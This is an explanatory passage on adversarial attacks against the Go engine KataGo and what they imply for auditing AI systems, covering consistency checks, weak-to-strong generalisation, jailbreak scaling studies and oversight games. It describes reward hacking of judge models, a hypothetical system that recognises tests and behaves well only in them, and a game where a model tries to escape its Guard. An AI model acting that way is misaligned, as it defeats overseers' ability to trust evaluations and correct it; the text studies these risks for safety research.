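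### Could a larger collection of attacks be enough?

Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go engine fully by training it against enough different attacks, because an engine needs little training to resist any one fixed attack. The repaired engines also kept their old defences, and KataGo's second set of additions in 2024 worked faster than its first in 2022. If the number of useful ways to attack a loop is limited, a defender could eventually cover them all.

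But the experiments don't show how many attacks that would take. After nine rounds of training, the engine still lost to an attack with a slightly different inner shape. A person can apply the rule "check whether the loop can be captured" to a shape they have never seen, while the engine seems to need examples of each variation. Training would remove the failure only if the engine started generalising from those examples or the list of attacks were short, and there is little evidence yet for either.

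Another obstacle is that defenders, like attackers, need a lot of compute to find attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that need less, such as latent adversarial training, which looks for changes to a network's internal activations that would make it fail. This could supply many more examples, because the defender would not need to train a complete Go player to produce each failure. But more efficient ways to find attacks could also help attackers.

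Other possible defences would change how the engine learns. One is population training, in which the engine trains against varied opponents that could include some trained to exploit it. Another is to train the engine towards a Nash equilibrium, as was done with DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. That method worked even though Stratego's tree of possible continuations is about 10^175 times larger than Go's. Tseng and colleagues recommend both defences but did not test either on KataGo.

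They also suggest defences that update the engine while it is in use, so it can learn from an attack before the attacker perfects it. All the adversaries described here trained against frozen networks, and an engine that kept changing would be harder to study. Such defences would work best for an engine that runs only on its owner's servers. KataGo is open-source, so an attacker can download a copy, train against it in private and reveal the attack only in the first real game.

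## Does the case show that weaker auditors can check stronger systems?

Anyone who can download KataGo can search it in private for ways to beat it, and some of those people will want to report what they find. The optimistic reading of the Go results is that such an auditor doesn't need to play Go as well as KataGo does. In steps, the argument is:

1. Finding a failure in a system takes less skill than matching the system's performance.
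2. A fairly cheap automatic search found a failure in KataGo that about three years of public use had missed.
3. People could then understand the failure, reproduce it and report it.
4. Auditors who are weaker than a system can therefore find serious failures in it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that learned attacks could be an important tool for finding hidden faults in AI systems. As far as they know, nobody had exploited either the passing weakness or the cyclic one before their work. In a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, they recommended such attacks for improving or validating safety-critical systems. Gleave and colleagues call adversarial testing essential for any high-stakes use. None of them claims that weak auditors can check strong systems in general. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) come closer in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, where they argue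 that people who can't judge whether a superhuman system's decisions are correct can still catch it contradicting itself.

The adversary plays at about 17 kyu, which supports the claim about skill. An attacker can win with a single plan that works, even if KataGo answers every other plan correctly. The claim about public use needs a qualification, because Wu had noticed by about 2021 that several engines misjudged cyclic groups. The search added a way to lead KataGo into such a position from an empty board. It used 10 to 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's own training, which is a small amount only by that comparison.

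Other people reproduced the results. Wu independently confirmed both weaknesses. The team published its code and put the adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it beat other bots but lost to novices. The team also gave Wu game records to use in KataGo's training.

But the auditing effort as a whole was weak only at Go. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, researchers supplied thousands of GPU-days of computation, and a 6-dan amateur worked out what the adversary was doing. The case is evidence about auditors who lack a system's skill but have ample other resources.

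### What the search depended on

Go's rules decide who has won, so a program that understands little about the game can still tell when KataGo has failed. A weak player who disagreed with KataGo's confident estimates would normally be wrong, and only the capture of KataGo's stones shows that the estimates were mistaken. Where no rule settles the result, an auditor who sees a strange decision can't tell whether it is a mistake or a good decision they don't understand, so finding failures may take nearly as much skill as the system has.

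A second AI model could act as the judge, but Gleave and colleagues warn that a system trained to satisfy a helper model may learn to exploit the helper instead of doing its task. Even Go's scoring left some room for exploitation. Players disputed whether the pass-adversary's wins were real, and for part of its training the gift-adversary stalled until the program scored an unfinished board. Because a search finds whatever its scoring rewards, an auditor with imperfect scoring may use the whole budget finding faults in the scoring rather than in the system.

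The adversary also played about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. Nobody could audit a human champion this way, because the champion would remember the earlier games. If an AI system changes during the audit, a trick may stop working before the adversary has perfected it. The continually updated defences that Tseng and colleagues suggest would therefore hinder auditors as much as attackers.

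An audit's results can also go out of date when the developer releases a new version. The adversary that Wang and colleagues retrained against KataGo's May 2023 network won nearly half its games against that network. It won 12.75 per cent of 400 games against a KataGo network of a different design, which it hadn't trained on, with the same amount of search. The attack still sometimes worked, but someone who tested only the second network with this adversary would have thought the problem much smaller.

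Gray-box access let the adversary run KataGo's network to predict each reply. Without it, an auditor can still look for faults in a similar system and try them on the real target. The original adversary won a few games against Leela Zero this way, and Pelrine needed no access beyond ordinary play on a public server. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. An auditor could do the same if an open system has the same weakness. The Go results include no case of someone finding such a weakness in a closed system without having a similar system to run.

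KataGo also did not hide its faults. It has no concept of an audit, and its training did not reward playing differently in one. Suppose instead that a system fails in 10 per cent of ordinary uses but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. An auditor would see about two failures in 400 tests, compared with about 40 in 400 ordinary uses. The auditor would need tests that are hard and also look like ordinary use, and the Go experiments provide no evidence of how difficult those are to design.

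A milder version of this problem can occur without any intent to hide something. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find and remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover. Repairs then remove the ones that auditors report. The remaining weaknesses are therefore the ones that the usual methods are worst at finding.

Compute matters because an auditor who stops training an attack too early can draw the wrong conclusion. When the adversary first learned to beat KataGo playing without search, it still lost nearly every game against KataGo with 4,096 visits. An auditor who stopped at that point for lack of money could reasonably have reported, wrongly, that search fixes the problem. Later attacks took much less compute because they started from earlier ones, so an auditor who has kept old attacks has an advantage over a newcomer. But for a large commercial model, even a few per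 cent of the training compute would be beyond most outside auditors.

### Finding, explaining, repairing and certifying

"Checking" a system can mean at least four different jobs, and the Go researchers got further with some than with others.

| Job | The passing weakness | The cyclic weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure | Done, with 20 GPU-days of training | Done, with 2,223 GPU-days |
| Explain it | KataGo passes too early under a computer scoring rule | People can describe and teach the trick, but nobody has confirmed why the network misjudges loops |
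| Repair it | A rule in KataGo's code stops it | New cyclic attacks have beaten every repaired network tested |
| Certify that it is gone | Possible by reasoning from the code | Nobody has done this |

A beginner-level program found both weaknesses, but it took a strong amateur to explain how the cyclic attack works, and the best hypothesis about its cause comes from KataGo's developer. Skill at Go therefore helped people understand the attack, even at a level far below KataGo's.

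Certifying is different because it requires a claim about every possible opponent. The patch against early passing shows one way to make such a claim. Anyone who understands its rule about when KataGo may pass can see, without watching it play, that the program won't lose a game by passing too soon. But the guarantee covers only that failure, and the patched program still lost to the cyclic-adversary.

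Nobody has a comparable rule for cyclic groups, because the engine's faulty judgement of them is spread through a network of learned numbers. That leaves testing, and one set of test games shows how much it can reveal.

### Four hundred games without a loss

KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training. Wang and colleagues later played the original cyclic-adversary against the May 2023 network, and KataGo, at 1,600 visits, won all 400 games.

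Let *p* be the adversary's true chance of winning a game under those conditions. If the games are independent, the chance that it loses all 400 is (1 − *p*)^400. This equals 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075.

If *p* were any higher, a run of 400 losses would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The result therefore gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.75 per cent on the adversary's win rate. (A two-sided interval would put the upper limit at about 0.92 per cent.)

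The team then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. The new version won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) against the same May 2023 network. That is more than 60 times the upper bound, even though KataGo was now searching more, with 4,096 visits.

The bound was still correct, but it covers only how often one opponent, playing in its usual way, would beat that network at that setting. The retrained adversary is a different opponent and produces different positions. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the highest win rate any opponent could achieve. Testing one opponent gives an upper limit on that opponent's win rate, but only a lower limit on the highest.

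More games would not have fixed this. A run of 40,000 wins would have reduced the bound to about 0.0075 per cent, and the retrained adversary would have won just as often. The team also could not have tested a random sample of opponents, because there is no obvious population to sample from. An attacker wouldn't choose at random anyway, but would examine the repaired system and train against its remaining weaknesses.

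The test also used the same adversary as the repair. Roughly the last 13 per cent of the network's training steps had included positions from that adversary's games. A perfect score showed that KataGo had learned to handle those positions and others like them, but it was weak evidence that it could handle loops in general.

The 47 per cent win rate is serious because the adversary won by capturing loops that a person could easily have saved. The rate alone isn't alarming, since an exact copy of the network would win half its games.

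The same thing happened with the May 2024 network. The gift-adversary won none of 200 games against it, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on that adversary's win rate. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big-adversary, which won most of its games even when the network used 65,536 visits.

An auditor who finds no successful attack can report which methods they tried, from which starting points, with how much compute and against which version of the system. This helps a developer who wants to know whether an attack exists that needs little compute. It does not establish the minimum compute an attack would need, because someone could always find a more efficient method. The ICML talk recommended adversarial optimisation for "validating" systems, which is right if "validating" means testing them harder, but not if it means proving they are safe.

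### Looking for contradictions when nobody knows the answer

In Go, the auditor can wait for the final score. Fluri and colleagues asked what an auditor can do when nobody knows which answer is correct. Their method uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, a forecaster who gives a football team a 50 per cent chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage.

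For each check, the auditor chooses a condition *P* on the inputs and a condition *Q* on the outputs such that whenever *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) holds, the true answers must satisfy *Q*. If *P* holds but the system's answers *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), … do not satisfy *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. The auditor doesn't learn which one, but doesn't need to be able to answer the questions.

They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win), and in the main tests it searched 400 positions for each rating. An amateur chess player can see why each of these rules should hold:

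- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change its evaluation.
- **Mirroring.** If White and Black swap positions, the player in the same situation should get the same evaluation.
- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.

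The researchers tested the first three rules on 400,000 positions from a database of chess games. For board transformations, they generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, applied seven rotations or reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluations. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluations differed by more than each amount.

| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
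|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 6.1% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.07% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

If a draw counts as half a win, a difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points of expected score. Leela's evaluations differed by more than that in roughly 180 of the positions for board transformations, 120 for recommended moves and 40 for forced moves. The board-transformation figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because each position in that test had several chances to produce a large difference and was randomly generated rather than taken from a real game.

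Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0 per cent, because the move let White threaten checkmate. The contradiction exposed a blunder that could have made Leela lose a game. Many of the smaller differences probably wouldn't affect a result.

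More search reduced the number of contradictions slowly, much as it did with KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also selected positions with a genetic algorithm instead of at random. The algorithm repeatedly modifies positions and keeps those that produce the largest contradictions. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09 per cent of the algorithm's positions, compared with 0.01 per cent of random ones. Two repeat runs gave 0.2 and 0.08 per cent. The algorithm was much better at finding serious failures, but it found fewer differences above 0.05 than random testing did (about 9 per cent against 15).

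Stockfish, another superhuman chess engine, failed some of the same checks both with its neural network and with an older evaluation method that human experts wrote. Contradictions of this kind can therefore occur without neural networks.

The main limit of the method is that it can miss errors a system makes consistently. Rotating the board probably wouldn't have revealed KataGo's weakness, because KataGo may overrate a loop in every orientation. The recommended-move check might have worked, since KataGo's estimate can collapse within two moves as the capture approaches. But an auditor would first have needed a position containing a surrounded loop, and ordinary games rarely produce one.

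Wang and colleagues built matched positions, with a loop complete in one and broken in the other. These are a consistency check that KataGo fails. But to build them, the team had to know already that loops mattered, and its Go expert had to judge that the altered stone did not matter. Consistency checks reduce the skill an auditor needs only when the auditor can state the rule being checked without that kind of knowledge.

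Later work has mostly applied the idea to language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests forecasts of future events, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes an automated set of tests for ten models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) used financial questions with known answers to measure how much such checks can miss. It found that 60 per cent of the models' wrong answers were highly consistent. Fluri and colleagues had warned that finding no contradictions does not mean a system has no faults, and that proving a system consistent is usually hard.

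### Why auditing differs from weak-to-strong generalisation

A weaker party can also help by training the stronger system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can become more accurate than the weaker model, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalisation.

They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

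(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the large model trained on correct answers 90, the student has recovered half the gap. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Encouraging GPT-4 to make confident predictions, even when it disagreed with the supervisor, raised the share recovered to nearly 80 per cent.

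In this kind of training, the student learns from the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend partly on how accurate the weak model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The cyclic adversary would be a terrible supervisor by that standard. It could still find failures because each win was checked against the rules of Go, so its poor judgement elsewhere did no harm.

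Burns and colleagues also have reason to expect success because the strong model may already have learned the right answer, in which case the weak labels only need to bring it out. KataGo seems not to have learned the right answer for many cyclic positions, since its network misjudges them and even a very deep search often fails to correct it. The performance gap is also an average over test questions, so a strong model could recover 80 per cent of it and still fail on nearly every example of some rare kind, as KataGo does with loops.

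The approaches can overlap when a developer trains a system on the failures that an auditor has found. Wu did this with the cyclic positions, but KataGo learned their values from the results of games it played on from those positions, so the training didn't rely on the adversary's evaluations.

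## Does it show that superhuman skill can rest on brittle concepts?

Latest had learned from about 57 million games when researchers attacked it, yet it couldn't reliably tell when a loop of its own stones was in danger. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might have saved the group. On the pessimistic reading of the Go results, a player who understood what keeps a group alive would not fall into the trap, so KataGo must have become superhuman without that understanding. If that can happen in Go, other systems that perform very well on average may also lack concepts that their performance seems to require.

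### What the pessimists claim

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from its author's experience of learning Go. Liberties, living groups and dead groups are among the game's most basic ideas, and the author improved largely by getting better at recognising and using them. Because Go has few concepts, the author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors had learned these robustly. KataGo had instead learned something similar that worked well enough in training but failed under attack.

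Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote Wang's paper, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, quotes the remark in *David beats Go-liath* and agrees with it. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or relied partly on huge amounts of data. He concludes that nobody can be sure such systems will generalise to new circumstances.

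Russell was more careful in his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) suggests that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because they may fail in situations unlike their training data. But he also told the senators that an average human player could beat programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. That rating is about right for KataGo with a few thousand visits, but he understated the player's skill, since Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur and nobody has shown that an average player can beat an engine at that level.

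One case in Go can't establish how common the problem is elsewhere, but Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as an informative case because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was further above human level than AI systems in broader fields were in 2023, and its opponent in every training game was trying to beat it. Its average performance should therefore have been a better guide to its worst case than in most fields. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), another version of the article by Gleave and colleagues, adds that many people had expected such weaknesses to disappear once systems became capable enough, an expectation that KataGo clearly contradicts.

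Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play is the reason, a system trained on more varied data might have fewer weaknesses of this kind, or just different ones.

### A concept, or something close to one?

The essay treats KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from AI alignment research. In one version, explained by a commenter under the essay, certain concepts act as attractors, so any learner will end up with them even though there are endless possible concepts, including slightly distorted copies of every familiar one. A learner that studied trees, for example, would acquire the ordinary concept of a tree, not one that differed from it in a few odd cases. If the hypothesis were true, people could expect to share many concepts with an advanced AI system, which would make the system easier to understand.

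KataGo seems to have learned a distorted concept of liberties. According to this commenter, its concept matches the real one almost everywhere in normal play, but an attacker can exploit the small difference to win. The commenter calls this "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis.

Wu replied in the same discussion that the true count of liberties and the faulty running total he suspects KataGo uses are both simple concepts, and that they hardly ever give different answers in ordinary games. He estimates that fewer than 0.1 per cent of games contain a large loop that isn't already safe for some other reason, and that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. With so little evidence to separate the two concepts, a small difference in how easy they are to learn could decide which one the network learns.

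Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that convolution and scarce data were the main causes, though evidence from the vision transformer has since weakened the case that convolution is a main cause. Even if Wu is right, his explanation doesn't solve the problem for the strict form of the hypothesis. Another commenter tried to defend the hypothesis by suggesting that natural abstractions are real but hard to find. The first commenter replied that a concept is hardly "natural" if it is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it.

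It could still be true that learners acquire the same concepts when their experience includes enough cases to rule out similar but incorrect concepts. This weaker hypothesis is much less reassuring, because developers often don't know which cases are missing.

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer all make the same mistake as KataGo. Separately trained programs therefore converged on similar behaviour, but not on the behaviour of a person who understands loops. Because they all learned by AlphaZero-style training, their agreement is weak evidence about learners in general.

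The essay suggests that KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or that there might be "a huge field of miscalibrations" in which a new adversary always finds a new exploit. The later experiments fit neither possibility well. New attacks kept succeeding, but most were variations on the same loop. Many of the adversaries had started from an earlier cyclic one, which would have steered them towards loops. Two, however, started from a checkpoint that had not yet learned to use loops. One of these found the gift attack and the other a new kind of cyclic attack. This looks more like a few faults that are hard to remove than an endless supply of unrelated ones, although only two searches started fresh.

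### Evidence that such networks do learn concepts

Two studies of AlphaZero's chess network give strong evidence that these programs have some real concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that human players use, such as material advantage and king safety, in a network that had never seen a human game. They fitted simple linear formulas to predict each concept from the network's activations at different layers and stages of training. When such a formula works on new positions, the network must contain information about the concept in an accessible form. They could read many human concepts from the trained network this way.

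In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns associated with its choices, then kept those that human games did not already express well and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions. All four did better the second time. With only four participants, some of the improvement could be due to practice or luck, but the result suggests that self-play can produce ideas that even the best human players can learn from.

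Neither study contradicts the evidence from KataGo. If a formula predicts a concept accurately on ordinary positions, that is little evidence about rare ones. If large unsafe loops appear in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, a concept that was wrong about every such loop could still look almost perfect in a test of this kind. A concept can also be new and useful without being correct everywhere. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a network's concepts can be more accurate than a champion's over most of the game and less accurate than a beginner's in one part of it. The claim that KataGo has no understanding of Go is too strong.

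In *go lives*, Lantz interviews Nate Morse, a Go teacher who thinks the world's top player can read out sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo did in a recent match. The cyclic attack defeats what Morse considers KataGo's great advantage, its judgement of who is ahead.

### Ladders and the Flying Dagger

Engines have had elementary weaknesses before, and developers have fixed some of them. In a reply to the essay on behalf of his team, Tony Wang mentions ladders and the Flying Dagger opening. Both used to trouble many engines, but specific countermeasures now prevent anyone from using either to beat KataGo consistently. One might reasonably expect developers to fix the weakness with loops too.

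But the two repairs worked differently. Extra training largely fixed the Flying Dagger, because a large set of examples can cover most of what matters in a single opening. The ladder repair used ordinary code to give the network the answer, so it made the engine stronger without showing that the network could learn to read ladders reliably by itself.

Loops are more like ladders than like the Flying Dagger, because a person can apply one principle to a loop of any size or shape. But code cannot determine whether a loop is safe as easily as it can resolve a ladder, because the loop's safety depends on the whole fight around it. An extra input marking large loops might help the network detect them, but it would not indicate who would win.

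Repairs also don't carry over to new engines unless developers add them. The vision transformer misplayed the Flying Dagger years after the weakness had become well known. Morse says enthusiasts still collect positions that KataGo misjudges, usually very complicated life-and-death problems, and like to train KataGo on them. This works once someone has noticed a problem, but the pessimistic argument is mostly about problems that nobody has noticed yet.

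Tony Wang also says that, to his team's knowledge, their exploit was the first that, without repeating a specific sequence of moves, consistently beat top programs using substantial search. The cyclic attack works from many different positions, so it is better evidence of a faulty concept than repeating the key moves from a game the engine once lost, which exploits a particular mistake.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

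No program plays Go perfectly, so the existence of an exploit doesn't show that KataGo lacks a concept. But KataGo's weaknesses could all have been so subtle that only another superhuman player could use them. The essay's author makes this point about the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. A computer that studied his games would find flaws, but the author expects that only a very strong grandmaster could exploit them.

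Another objection is that people learn from their losses, while KataGo's network doesn't change between games. Someone who lost a large loop of stones would probably ask why and watch for the trick in the next game, so 1,000 games against KataGo make the attack look more reliable than it would be against a person.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, is a good example of human adaptation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that he prepared for the July 2026 match by training against an AI program of similar strength. At first he could not win a game even with two handicap stones, but he won more often as he practised. In the match, according to Morse, KataGo started a long and complicated opening sequence that would have been very hard to work out at the board, but Shin had learned the answers from KataGo and memorised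 them.

But KataGo's developers did give it chances to adapt by retraining it on the attacks. Each time, it learned to handle those attacks and then lost to another loop. People seem to adapt faster partly because they can work out the principle from a single example, the ability the pessimists say KataGo lacks. The complaint is a good reason not to treat the 97 per cent win rate as a forecast of how a human champion would fare, but it does not explain why retraining generalised so poorly.

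Nobody has searched a human champion for blind spots by playing a million games against an unchanging copy. One commenter imagines someone doing this with a simulation of Carlsen and asks whether a player who used the resulting trick would really have beaten him. The essay's author compares it to ordinary preparation with a computer. A player can't memorise every continuation, so the computer's discovery has to be compressed into an idea the player can remember and apply, which chess players would call a tactic. This is a good answer to who deserves the credit, but it doesn't show that champions are free of similar blind spots. People make systematic errors in other areas, such as visual illusions, that persist despite a lifetime of experience.

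Tseng and colleagues propose a human-robustness standard, under which an engine fails if an ordinary person could intentionally do better by taking over in the same position. This answers part of the complaint, because KataGo does not have to be unbeatable to pass. It fails because the saving moves are easy for people to find.

But the comparison is one-sided, because the positions come from a search for KataGo's faults. An equivalent test of people would involve searching for positions in which a champion reliably fails, then checking whether a much weaker player could deliberately do better. Nobody has done this. Human robustness in these positions therefore shows that KataGo lacks something ordinary players have, but it can't show that people have no comparable gaps.

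### Does the word "superhuman" still fit?

KataGo still beats people who play normal Go against it. Before his match with KataGo, which marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Shin Jin-seo said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible". He received two handicap stones, which gave him a lead of about 18.5 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he resigned the first game after 245 moves, although his estimated chance of winning had once exceeded 99 per cent. He then won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

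The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary, so Shin did better than many people expected. The result may still understate KataGo's strength. According to Morse, the organisers had turned down some settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games, and the sponsors may let it compute during its opponent's turns next time. He also says FineArt wins around 90 per cent of its casual two-stone games against professionals. Shin would not say he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

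Shin won by playing for territory, helped by his memorised opening, and accounts of the match don't describe a cyclic attack. He said beforehand that players in AlphaGo's day could lure an AI program into mistakes with clever moves, but that they now had to match it in skill. Each win earned him an extra 50 million won (about $33,400), which gave him a reason to use any trick that still worked. But he also wanted to show his own style of Go, so his choice to play for territory is only weak evidence that KataGo has become resistant to cyclic attacks.

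The essay's title states that no Go program is superhuman. An earlier version said that Go had been "unsolved", and readers objected that it had never been solved. A game is solved when people know the result of perfect play and how to achieve it, and nobody knows this for Go or chess. The author had meant "solved" in the looser sense that AI researchers sometimes use, that a program can beat every human, and changed the title. One commenter had also found the old title misleading because people had won only with a strategy that came from a computer search that took a lot of computing power. The author cares about the score of the match, regardless of where the winner's knowledge came from.

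In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Cohen sees no conflict in saying that AI plays Go far better than any human and that humans can still exploit and defeat it. "Superhuman" is accurate as a prediction about games in which both sides try to play good Go, and Shin's match supports it. But people could still beat the engine at least through KataGo's December 2023 network, which Pelrine beat at 4,096 visits.

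### When the victim is the judge

A network with a flawed concept can do more damage when it scores another AI system than when it plays a game itself. When developers can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, they may train a second model to score its behaviour and then train the system to get high scores. The warning by Gleave and colleagues about helper models applies here. They add that the system may become very good at pursuing the wrong objective, a problem known as reward hacking, in the version of their article published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. FAR AI makes the same argument in its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

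The judge corresponds to the victim in the Go attacks, and the system in training corresponds to the adversary. That system can exploit the judge without intending to cheat. Like the adversary that played KataGo, it tries many approaches against another network, and its training reinforces whatever scores well.

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and makes only one kind of mistake. One answer in 10,000 is worthless, but the judge gives it 10. No other answer deserves or receives more than 9. On randomly chosen answers the judge looks excellent, because its mistakes add only 0.001 to the average score. Now a system produces *n* random answers and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. The chance that it keeps a worthless answer is

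1 − 0.9999^*n*.

| Answers tried | Chance of keeping a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. Training can find the error faster than random sampling, because once a worthless answer has scored 10, the system becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

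An exploited judge can be harder to detect than an exploited KataGo. KataGo's mistaken confidence ends when the adversary captures its stones and it loses the game. If the judge's score is the only measure of success, an exploited judge keeps giving good scores, and the problem stays hidden unless someone checks the work another way.

As defences, developers can stop training early, keep the system close to behaviour that people have already checked, or retrain the judge on the errors they find. The last of these is adversarial training, which did not make KataGo safe even after repeated rounds. Gleave and colleagues therefore call for "fault-tolerant" methods of alignment, which would still work if the judge had weaknesses.

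The comparison with Go is limited because the adversary had no realistic way to beat KataGo except by a trick. A system that can already do its task may find it easier to earn a high score by doing the task well than by finding a rare error in the judge. The risk that a system will exploit such errors should be greatest on tasks it cannot yet do well, and on those where people find it hardest to check the judge's scores.

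## Do weaker auditors find failures in language models too?

An auditor looks for failures in a language model mostly by writing prompts and reading the replies. A failure might be a harmful answer, a false claim or a hidden goal. Testers call this search red-teaming. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 partly match the Go result. A general-purpose model that just tries to think of good prompts usually fails against a much more capable target, but a small model trained against one particular target can do far better.

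### What happens as the target pulls ahead

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair trying to jailbreak the other. The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The attackers were open models that the researchers had first trained not to refuse, because a model that declines to attack would look like a weak attacker. Each attacker used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A separate model then judged whether the target had complied.

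Attacks succeeded more often with more capable attackers and less often against more capable targets. The success rate fell gradually as targets' scores approached the best attacker's (about 62 per cent), then quickly once they passed it.

To describe this trend, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap between an attacker that scores *a* and a target that scores *t* as logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The logit makes a difference of a few points count for more near 0 or 100 per cent than in the middle. Their median trend across targets is

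logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Some invented scores show how steep this is:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

They also use the line to forecast how well people will do, assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. Against a model that scores 95 per cent, the human's predicted success rate is about 11 per cent. This forecast is speculative, because an exam score is a poor measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking. Even among the models, success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, perhaps because jailbreaking is partly persuasion.

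Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Developers rarely disclose how much safety training a model has had, so some of the apparent effect of capability could come from newer models having better defences.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies supervision instead of jailbreaking. In its games, one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, Houdini, from getting past it. Depending on the game, the Guard has to identify a secret killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, spot malicious code hidden in a program, or keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis. The researchers measured each model's general capability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then rated the models separately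 in each role of each game and fitted lines relating these ratings to general capability.

They used these lines to estimate how well a chain of supervision would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. If the last model is 400 Elo points above the first, the best chain succeeds 9.4 per cent of the time in the escape game, 10.0 per cent in the code game, 13.5 per cent in Mafia and 51.7 per cent in debate. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are predictions from the fitted lines, because the team played only single games, not whole chains.

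More capability did not always make Houdini harder to supervise. In debate and the escape game, Houdini's results hardly changed with its general rating. In the code game, stronger models produced more malicious code that worked, but that code was no harder to notice.

By either team's measure, KataGo's adversary should almost never win, because it is a beginner playing a superhuman engine. But it had practised against that engine for about a million games, while Panfilov's attackers had 25 attempts at each request and no training on their targets. Engels and colleagues drew their lines on the assumption that a model's skill at a game follows from its general capability, which fails for an adversary trained against a single victim. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not hold for a weak model trained to be a strong attacker. Their results apply to auditors that have not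 trained on their target, so they don't contradict the Go result.

### Auditors that train on one target

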